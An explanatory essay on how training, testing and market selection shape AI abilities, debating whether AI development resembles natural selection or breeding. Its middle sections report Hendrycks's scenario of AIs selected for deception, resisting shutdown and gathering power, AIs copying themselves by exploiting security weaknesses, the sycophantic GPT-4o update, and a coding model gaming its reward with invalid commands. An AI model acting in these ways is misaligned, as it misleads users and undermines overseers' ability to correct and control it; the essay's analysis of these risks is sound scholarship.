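# Why Markets Reward Narrow Competence in AI: How Abilities Are Selected and Which Gaps Remain

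## How an AI system's abilities are chosen

The abilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the tasks it performs to a useful standard, such as translating a contract or repairing a faulty program. Most commercial systems are now built on large language models, which learn to continue text and are then trained further for particular uses. Companies sell many of them as general-purpose models, meaning one trained model for many tasks, but their abilities are uneven. This is partly because computing power, good data and skilled staff are scarce, so someone must repeatedly choose which abilities get more of them.

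Selection here means only that some versions and abilities of an AI system survive and others do not. The selection environment is everything that determines which ones survive: training targets, tests, buyers, users, investors and rules. Andrej Karpathy writes of "commercial evolution" in *The space of minds*, but selection does not have to involve biology.

### One ability, from first training to investment

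Fixing software bugs is a convenient ability to follow, because developers have published details of it at nearly every stage.

An AI model's training begins with text, as Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The model receives a passage with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the true word more probable. Nobody asks the model to fix bugs at this stage. The developer's staff choose the mixture of text, which varies.

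In recent models, developers shift that mixture towards software in a later phase called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives figures for two of these models. GLM-5's midtraining used about 1.55 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 160 billion of these, roughly a tenth, came from software engineering data that its developers built from about ten million pairs of a reported problem and the code change that addressed it. Qwen3-Coder-Next's midtraining used 600 billion tokens from whole code repositories, in 370 programming languages. Runs of this size take weeks or months, so selecting abilities this way is slow and a bad mixture is expensive to correct.

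A company can also skip the first step and choose among finished models. Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI built in, did this for its coding model Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, after testing candidates on their knowledge of coding and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code and tracked a program's changing state. It then trained the model further on text that was mostly code. To test whether this extra training affected later results, Cursor gave copies of a smaller model three different amounts of it, then put them all through the same later training. The copies that had predicted code better scored higher after that later training.

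Post-training, the next stage, shapes a model for particular uses. For bug fixing, the main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and a training program adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. The variation now lies in the model's own attempts, and training selects among them by score.

The abilities an AI system gains depend heavily on which tasks can be scored. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a process for turning real software repairs into training exercises. The developers filter repositories and problem reports, rebuild each case in a sandbox, and aim to give every exercise tests that pass or fail. A repair that no test can confirm is likely to be dropped, although another model can judge it instead. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a model as judge because most of its cases could not be run. Training levelled off quickly, within 40 to 50 steps,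 and the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, rose slightly, from 41.9% to 44.3% in one test set-up and from 49.8% to 50.8% in another.

The choice of exercises matters as much as their number. *BuggyMLE* (2026) trained a small model on bugs planted in machine-learning code. The model went on to fix more ordinary software bugs than before when the exercises covered every difficulty, but fewer when they were all easy or all hard. Training can also reward more than correctness. Cursor's researchers rewarded coding style and clear communication, penalised the model for leaving items on its own to-do list unfinished, and applied a length penalty that was heaviest on easy requests. Most developers have taught such working habits in post-training, though *daVinci-Dev* (2026) tests teaching some of them, such as finding the right file and rerunning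 the tests after an edit, in midtraining.

Staff next use internal tests to compare whole versions of a model and decide which to release. Cursor's test suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' working sessions. One task gives the model production logs full of irrelevant warnings and a brief complaint that the program reports failure after three attempts, even though the second and third succeeded. The cause is a fault in a build tool. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 for two public SWE-bench tests, and has a far shorter description. Two models could therefore tie on the public tests and differ widely on Cursor's. Tests also become less informative over time. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* recounts that OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified results after finding that leading models could reproduce the official repairs from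 memory. Cursor regularly replaces its tasks, which keeps them informative and ties them closely to the work its engineers happen to do.

Trials on users are much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor puts a version into its product, converts users' reactions into scores, adjusts the model, checks it against internal tests and releases the result. One round takes about five hours. For Tab, a model that suggests code as the programmer types, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step. The company compares versions by giving them to different users in A/B tests. In one test, edits by an updated Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

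An edit that stays in the code is a decent sign of a good repair, but a bad repair also stays if nobody notices it. Scoring can also have unintended effects, including weakening an ability. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so training pushed the model towards issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because these drew no penalty. Later, the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell until engineers changed the reward.

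Buyers then choose among products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, a developer gives Claude Code a task such as fixing a bug, and the system reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and returns the changes for review. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's revenue growth. A customer can stay with the product through several changes of model. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, so individual models have short commercial lives. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that customers have built Claude Code into their release and compliance procedures, and that this attachment lasts longer than any lead on a benchmark.

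Buyers also judge more than one ability at a time. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a temporary dip in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to rivals and to concerns about data retention, neither of which is specifically about bug fixing.

The slowest choice is how much to invest in the next round, and in what. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and has committed to spend hundreds of billions on computing power. He argues that the company could struggle to meet those commitments if demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation. Executives and investors thus have a strong reason to protect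 whatever earns the money, but they can spend it on other abilities. For example, revenue from repairing software can pay for training in law, biology or conversation.

### What "narrow" can mean

People call all sorts of AI systems narrow, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

A product can be sold for one use even when the model inside it is general. Claude Code is sold to programmers, but it runs on Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models, and Sacra notes that add-ons already extend it to documentation and analysis. Strong sales of such a product are weak evidence of how broad or narrow its model is.

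Some AI systems are trained for one field. Composer 2 is one of these, though its developers built it from a model with wider abilities. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is more purely specialised. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that both its design and its training targeted that one task.

Sometimes the word describes a broad model that will attempt almost any task but does some of them badly. The usual term for this is "jagged", which goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that has since been published in a journal. The paper proposed that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside it and others, apparently no harder, outside. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*,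 AI improved the performance of the skilled workers in the study by as much as 40% on tasks inside the frontier and lowered it by an average of 19 percentage points on tasks outside.

Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence", which he used in July 2024, but the credit should be shared. Within minutes of Karpathy using it, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, pointed to the earlier wording, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) reproduces their exchange in *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

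Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure of how uneven a model's abilities are compared with people's. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ. The result, z = (x − μ)/σ, is the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, capped at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z values across tasks. A model that beats or trails the human average by the same number of standard deviations on every task scores 0.

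Their worked example uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so z = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% where people average 64.2%, so z = −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores, or 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved on both tasks, and more on the one where the older model had been weak. Its z-scores were 2.29 and 0.47, so J fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to rate a model, and the researchers present the numbers only as an illustration. The human baselines also differ. The mathematics average comes from expert contestants, so the model's lead in mathematics would look larger in a comparison with ordinary adults.

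### Having a skill and being able to learn one

Even a long table of scores records only what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that this is the wrong thing to measure when assessing intelligence. He observed that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Doing either does not necessarily make the system better at the next task.

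His standard example is chess. People have to learn chess to play it well, and anyone who can learn it can probably learn many other things, so a person's skill at chess is evidence of wider ability. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without that wider ability, and neither the machine nor its methods carried over to anything except similar board games. A system that relies on extensive practice instead of built-in knowledge can be similarly narrow. OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but within days of its public release, lesser players had found ways to beat it reliably.

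Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks unknown in advance to them and their developers, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. His formal version separates the learner, called an "intelligent system", from the "skill program" it generates. During training, the learner generates a skill program, receives a score for it and generates a better one. During evaluation, the final skill program faces new situations without the learner. The measure then credits the learner for the skill achieved, adjusted for how unfamiliar the new situations were and how much knowledge and practice the learner needed.

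Under this scheme, a finished bug-fixing model looks more like a skill program than a learner. It can handle bugs it has never seen that come from a familiar kind of work, an ability Chollet calls local generalization. Broad generalization would mean handling any situation in a whole field, including ones its makers had not foreseen. Extreme generalization would mean handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

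*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests how quickly a system learns, as distinct from which skills it already has. It places the system in an unfamiliar game-like environment and compares the number of actions the system needs to solve it with the number people need when they first encounter it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark risks measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. That objection weakens the test more than the distinction between having skills and learning quickly. The distinction matters for any argument about markets because, even if buyers pay only for skills, a developer may find that the cheapest way to supply many of them is a system that learns quickly.

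### The thesis and its cruxes

According to the thesis that markets reward narrow competence, the people who train, sell, buy and fund AI systems keep and extend the abilities that someone pays for. Because payment is for particular tasks, this selection favours narrow competence (high skill on a limited set of tasks, without matching skill elsewhere) over all-round intelligence (competence across most kinds of mental task, including those the system was not trained on).

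Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems outcompete general ones. Others make the more modest claim that developers put more training effort into the abilities customers pay for, which could leave a model able to do many things but much better at some than others. A third view, which opposes both, is that buyers pay for generality itself.

AI systems may improve at a task because the work pays well or because a machine can easily and reliably check the answers. Progress in bug fixing fits both explanations equally well, since bug fixing pays well and is easy to check. Distinguishing between them would require looking at work that pays well but is hard to check, or work that pays poorly but is easy to check.

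Training a model on one task can also affect how well it does others. If it usually improves them (transfer), paying for narrow skills could produce broad systems as a by-product. If it usually harms them (negative transfer), specialised systems gain an advantage. Commercially, the question is whether a firm with fifty kinds of work does better with fifty specialised systems or one general-purpose model, and whether economies of scope, the savings from making several products together, let a developer supply the general model more cheaply.

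The views also lead to different predictions about capability gaps, which are tasks on which a system is much weaker than its performance elsewhere would suggest. A gap might close as soon as someone offers money to close it, or as a side effect of progress elsewhere. Otherwise, it remains for the people who need that ability and cannot pay for it.

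## Whether AI development resembles natural selection or breeding

The idea that markets select AI abilities comes from biology, where selection can be natural or done by breeders. In natural selection, traits that help animals leave more offspring become more common, whether or not they benefit anyone. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and can aim for milk, speed or a mild temper. AI systems could acquire traits that no buyer asked for if their development resembles natural selection, but if it resembles breeding, their traits depend on what developers and buyers choose and how well they can judge what they are choosing.

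### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions a population must meet to evolve by natural selection, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine*. Individuals must differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). The different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents and offspring must be correlated in how much each contributes to future generations (inheritance). In 1985 Lewontin restated the conditions as abstract principles, which can apply to anything that varies and leaves successors, living or not.

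AI models vary because developers train different ones and customers adapt them to their own purposes. In animals and plants, variation comes largely from copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes. But a computer copies a model almost perfectly, so a person or a training program introduced nearly every difference between two models.

AI development also involves inheritance. A developer can start a new model from an old one, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even a developer that trains from scratch reuses designs, datasets and training environments that worked before. Unlike most animals, AI models can also inherit from outside their own lineage, because a company can adopt a rival's published technique. Bacteria swap genes across lineages too, but Boudry and Friederich argue that natural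 selection explains less as lineages mix more.

Differential reproduction is harder to define, since a model has no offspring in the ordinary sense. One could count its copies in use, competitors' imitations of it, or the successors its developer builds. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. By that standard, some AI models reproduce more than others.

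So AI development meets all three conditions, but so does the breeding of poodles. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for applying Darwin's theory outside biology, makes it easier to see why the conditions settle so little. It can be written as

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the amount of some trait in each individual, w is the number of successors the individual leaves, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors, and the bars mark averages. The covariance term measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term measures how the trait changes as it passes from individuals to their successors.

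Suppose one chatbot scores 2 for flattery and has one successor, while another scores 6 and has three. If the successors are exact copies, average flattery rises from 4 to 5. But if the developer retrains every successor to score two points lower than its predecessor, the average falls to 3, even though users still favoured the more flattering chatbot. The equation applies whether users, the developer or nobody intended the result.

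For this reason Boudry and Friederich use a finer scale, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls "Darwinian spaces". It places populations by how faithfully they copy, how smoothly small changes alter their success, and several other features. Typical Darwinian evolution proceeds by small, undirected variations. AI development is a marginal case because it often moves in large steps that engineers plan.

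### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that competition makes even this kind of evolution dangerous. In his account, firms and armies adopt AI because it is cheaper and more reliable than human labour. Those that hold back lose to their rivals, so AI keeps taking over human roles even if many people dislike it. Supervisors check the AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without needing to correct anything, they see the checks as a waste and drop them. Their instructions also become vaguer. A company that once described each advertisement in detail starts asking for a whole campaign, and may later give the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire.

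Selection then acts on how the systems behave. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another only tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has and a few more, so it tends to do better and competitors copy it. Deception can also help a system spread, because customers may adopt one that only seems useful. A system that is hard for its owners to switch off stays in use longer, and one that gathers money and influence has more ways to spread. Once AIs design the next generation of AIs, many generations could pass within minutes, and the original designers' intentions would soon have little effect on how the systems behave.

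Hendrycks calls the resulting systems selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense. They can do this without intending to, as a cuckoo does when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest. Hendrycks doubts that careful developers could prevent this by making their own systems safe, because less careful developers would outcompete them.

His historical evidence is mainly about transparency. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue used to play chess. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, was stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. This history is good evidence that developers will sacrifice transparency for performance, but weaker evidence about deception and power-seeking, because selection would favor those traits only if they made people more likely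 to buy and release the systems that had them.

### Selection by breeders

Whether those traits help depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. It starts with a minimal definition that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody with foresight chooses. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between breeding and blind selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect Lewontin's conditions, but they say it is decisive for predicting traits.

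Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which of them to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Dog breeders often killed aggressive animals or refused to breed from them, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Developers could have a similar effect on AI by discarding deceptive or domineering systems.

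Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated system can still be dangerous. Breeders produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping complete control of their reproduction.

The market is a harder case because nobody in it chooses the overall result. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition does not always erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. However, passengers can easily recognise such a disaster, while someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may be very happy with it.

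An intelligent AI might also work out how people are selecting it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish without explaining how it evolved to be so. For natural selection to produce a selfish AI, selfishness would have to build up over many generations while developers failed to select against it. They accept that deceptive AI could arise in some other way.

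They also concede that blind selection could begin if AI systems "go feral", meaning that the systems copy themselves without human supervision. Copies that varied and competed for computing time and money might well develop the traits that Hendrycks fears. The two sides therefore agree about what blind selection would do, but disagree about whether a competitive market is similar enough to have the same effects.

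### What developers actually select

*The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) compares what evolution selects with what machine learning selects. Evolution acts on whole organisms, which must survive long enough to reproduce. In AI development, a training program keeps parameter values that reduce errors on training tasks. Researchers keep designs that learn efficiently, training methods that reliably produce useful systems, and data that lead to the behaviour they want. A system does not score better at any of these stages for continuing to exist. Karpathy draws a similar contrast between animals and language models.

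In natural selection, an animal that dies without offspring passes on no genes, but AI developers can still use a poor intermediate version of a model to learn how to improve it. It is also unclear which individual would count as the survivor in AI development, since many AI products combine several models that run only for the length of a task.

Drexler concludes that a basic drive to survive does not emerge by default. He acknowledges that models can behave as if they had one, because they learn from text about people who want to stay alive and gain power. Some kinds of training could also encourage such behaviour.

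This is a good answer about training, but the market can still reward persistence. Hendrycks describes selection for AIs that are inconvenient to remove. Customers' attachment to Claude Code is a mild form of this, though it protects the product more than any particular model inside it.

Drexler is more worried that selection will make AI systems too good at pleasing people. He compares them with domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and agreeable. He also compares them with social media algorithms, which he blames for addiction and polarisation even though they did what their designers selected them to do. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that rewarding models for answers people approve of could make them sycophantic, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model for roughly that reason.

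### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

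OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers in several ways, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. User ratings probably made matters worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

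The checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but OpenAI had no release test for it. The company went ahead because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to a user who quoted the explanation on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even if A/B tests look good.

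OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of the various changes, so it does not show how much of the flattery came from user ratings. Still, the episode looks much more like breeding than natural selection. The company controlled the model's release and could reverse it within days. Yet it had produced a trait that its own written guidelines discouraged. Even deliberate selection can produce unwanted traits when the breeder measures quality poorly.

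The case also counts against Boudry's claim in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives people. ChatGPT users rated models already in service, and their ratings helped train a successor. If users rate a misleading answer highly because they like it, later versions may give more such answers.

### AI that can evolve by itself

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask when AI systems might become capable of Darwinian evolution. Steels is an AI researcher, and the other two are evolutionary biologists. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They conclude from decades of digital evolution experiments that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably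 leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. For example, parasites and parasites of parasites emerged in Tierra, a closed digital world where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time.

They see some current research as moving towards the ecosystem scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still decide which agents reproduce, because they chose the tests. That seems right. An agent in this system leaves descendants largely by fixing bugs and solving coding exercises well, which is a narrow criterion even compared with those breeders use.

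The biologists' best objection to comparing AI with domestic animals is that people bred animals for traits that didn't affect human control over the animals' reproduction. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, developers will instead select AI for greater cognitive capacity, which may weaken human control. Boudry points out that chess programs now far outstrip grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program has one narrow skill and no information about its operators, so we can infer little from it about how hard it would be to control a general-purpose model that can write software, persuade people and operate a computer.

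Müller and colleagues also doubt that AI has a single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights. A firm may select for docility, and a platform may later select for engagement or an attacker for offensive ability. Boudry still considers this breeding. Thousands of people produced dog breeds and medieval crops without a common plan, and he thinks the variety of aims among those shaping AI makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. He accepts that such selection can do harm, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

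The dispute continued in *PNAS* in July 2026, when *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argued that breeders will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. OpenAI's tests had missed a failure that became obvious within days. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in computer security. It does not attribute this ability to evolution. Copying provides reproduction and inheritance, but to evolve, the copies would also have to differ in lasting ways that affected how far they spread.

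Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a practical version of Lewontin's test. They would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on things such as memories and code, and vary them. They would also look for selection pressures and access to outside resources such as cloud computers. A system could meet these criteria without being especially intelligent.

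If AI systems went feral, attempts to remove them might make them hardier, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues therefore want complete human control over AI reproduction. Boudry also supports strict precautions, but expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has permanently won.

### Breeding for breadth

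None of this makes narrow competence inevitable. Breeding can produce extreme specialists, such as dairy cattle, which give far more milk than their wild ancestors and, as Drexler notes, need people to manage them. But a breeder can also want versatility. A smallholder might prefer one dog that herds sheep and guards the house to two dogs that each do one job better.

Hendrycks expects some specialisation in AI, because users will adapt general models to their own needs. He compares this to an army, which does better with nurses and technicians as well as warriors. But in his main historical example, the more versatile system, AlphaZero, was also better at chess than the specialised Deep Blue.

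Animal breeders also face physical limits that may not apply to AI. For example, no breeder can give one dog both a greyhound's build and a mastiff's, but a developer can train a bug-fixing model on legal work too, and the model may improve at both, depending on how much learning one helps with the other. Developers can also copy one another's methods, so a technique that one firm invents for a specialised system may end up in a rival's general-purpose model. A product can also handle a broad range of tasks by combining several narrow models, similar to the collection of AI services that Drexler described in 2019.

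The number of selectors has no simple effect either. Dog owners with different needs can keep different breeds, but programmers, students and lawyers may all use the same general-purpose model. Boudry and Friederich expect a system with many applications to face many selection pressures. These could lead a developer to improve the model on all tasks, or mainly on those that matter to its most valuable customers. They could also favour a trait that appeals to many users whatever their task, such as flattery in GPT-4o.

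## The view that training effort follows payment

Some observers think general-purpose models are jagged because developers spend most of their scarce staff, data and computing power on the abilities wanted by the few customers who pay best. On this view, a model sold to many kinds of customer still lags in the abilities that earn less. The view is wrong if something other than expected payment guides developers, or if training on paid work improves the model's other abilities just as much.

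### What a failure costs

Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, made the basic argument in November 2025. An animal has to cope with many tasks while rivals actively try to beat it. As Karpathy puts it, "failing at any task means death", so evolution pushed animals towards general ability. A language model is under no such pressure, because people will go on using it to write software even if it miscounts the letter r in "strawberry".

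Karpathy argues that imitation of human text, rewards for solving chosen problems and users' reactions in A/B tests shape the model. It learns to guess what kind of task it faces and how to collect the reward, and its abilities are strong or weak depending on which tasks the developer included in training.

The comparison slightly overstates how broad animals' abilities are. Evolution has produced many narrow specialists, such as the koala, which lives almost entirely on eucalyptus leaves. But the argument doesn't depend on the comparison. It requires only that a model can stay bad at something for years without anyone withdrawing it, so that the developer has little reason to fix the weakness unless it drives away customers, causes embarrassment or breaks a rule.

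In an interview at an investors' event, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy discussed why OpenAI's GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. According to notes on the interview, he attributed the improvement largely to someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data, though it had looked like a result of the model's greater size. Users, he said, are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". The example is good evidence that an ability depends on the effort behind it, but poor evidence that effort follows payment, because there was no great market for a chatbot that played chess.

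### How profit steers invention

Economists have studied a more general version of the question for decades. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, asked why new technologies help some kinds of worker or resource more than others. He argued that inventors work on the technologies they expect to be profitable, and that two forces determine which ones those are.

One is the market size effect. An invention that makes a plentiful kind of worker more productive has many potential users, so it sells more. The other is the price effect. Goods that depend on a scarce kind of worker are expensive, so an invention that helps produce more of them earns more per use. In Acemoglu's model the two forces multiply:

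V₁/V₂ = (p₁/p₂)^(1/β) × (L₁/L₂)

An invention that helps one kind of worker is more valuable when the goods those workers produce sell at a higher price, and when there are more of those workers. These two effects oppose each other, because goods produced by a plentiful kind of worker tend to be cheaper. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily buyers can substitute one kind of worker for the other. If substitution is easy, having more workers lowers the price only slightly, so inventors favour the larger market. In the basic model, this happens whenever the elasticity of substitution, the standard measure of that ease, is above 1.

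Acemoglu used the framework to explain why technology favoured unskilled workers in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries but skilled workers in the later twentieth century. Drug development offers a more direct test, because an ageing population enlarges the market for some medicines and shrinks it for others. *Market Size in Innovation* used these demographic changes in the United States and found that companies introduced considerably more new drugs where the potential market had grown.

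Acemoglu was writing about workers and machines, so applying his theory to the abilities of an AI model is an analogy, though a fairly close one if kinds of work take the place of kinds of worker. Software development employs many people and pays them well, so both forces favour it. Far fewer people review contracts in company acquisitions, but each use of that ability is worth a lot. If anything, market size should matter more in AI than in most industries, because training an ability is expensive, while offering it to one more customer costs only the computing power to run the model.

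The theory is about expected profit, which may differ from this year's sales. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic cited the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, cautions that this is much more than AI companies can hope to collect. Still, a company that expects to sell to all those workers has a reason to train abilities that hardly anyone buys yet. Counting expected profit makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since a defender can describe almost any training as a bet on future payment. Useful evidence would show what developers knew and wanted when they chose which abilities to train.

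### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has 21 units of effort to divide among coding, legal work and poetry. Skill at each is the square root of the effort spent on it, so doubling a skill takes four times the effort. A unit of skill earns 4 in coding, 2 in legal work and 1 in poetry. If a, b and c are the three amounts of effort, the developer wants the highest possible value of

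R = 4√a + 2√b + √c, where a + b + c = 21

Revenue is highest when one more unit of effort would earn the same wherever the developer spent it. That extra unit earns about 4/(2√a) in coding, 2/(2√b) in legal work and 1/(2√c) in poetry. These amounts are equal when √a, √b and √c are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, which gives efforts of 16, 4 and 1. The skills are then 4, 2 and 1, and revenue is 21.

Effort is thus more unequal than payment. Coding earns four times as much as poetry per unit of skill and gets sixteen times the effort. Poetry still gets some effort because the first improvements in any skill take little. Dividing the effort equally would bring in about 18.5, and spending all of it on coding about 18.3. More total effort does not bring the skills closer in proportion. With 84 units, the best skill levels are 8, 4 and 2, so the poetry improves but remains a quarter as good as the coding.

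So far we have assumed that effort spent on one ability does nothing for the others. Now suppose there is transfer, so that half the effort spent on other abilities also counts towards each one. Poetry then gets its own 1 unit plus half of the other 20, making 11.

| Ability | Earnings per unit of skill | Effort | Skill without transfer | Skill with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4.3 |
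| Legal work | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Poetry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |

The same choices by the same developer now produce a model nearly as good at poetry as at legal work, so the size of the gaps depends on transfer as well as payment.

A developer who knew about the transfer would instead put all 21 units into coding, because the other abilities would improve anyway. The skills would then be about 4.6, 3.2 and 3.2, much more even than they were without transfer, and revenue would rise from 27.6 to 28.1. Someone who saw only the company's spending might wrongly expect an extremely narrow model.

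Real training does not divide into neat units, but Shu and Wei (2026) develop a similar idea mathematically in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. They treat training as a limited amount of change to a model's weights, with different changes serving different abilities. They prove that if those changes stay concentrated on some abilities for long enough, the gains must differ by at least a certain amount. Their theory covers how uneven training leads to uneven ability, but it does not mention customers or explain why the training was uneven.

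### OpenAI's choice in GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Some users found its writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model that OpenAI had promoted partly for its writing. When a questioner raised this at a meeting for developers in January 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, agreed. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports his explanation that OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

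Company heads rarely describe a trade-off this openly, and Altman's description closely matches the illustration. The circumstances suggest that money mattered, although he did not say that OpenAI neglected writing because writing earned less. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, describes coding as one of the most competitive business uses of AI, where Anthropic had by some counts overtaken OpenAI. The customers who tried GPT-5.2 before its release included Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, and the software companies Notion, Box, Shopify and Zoom.

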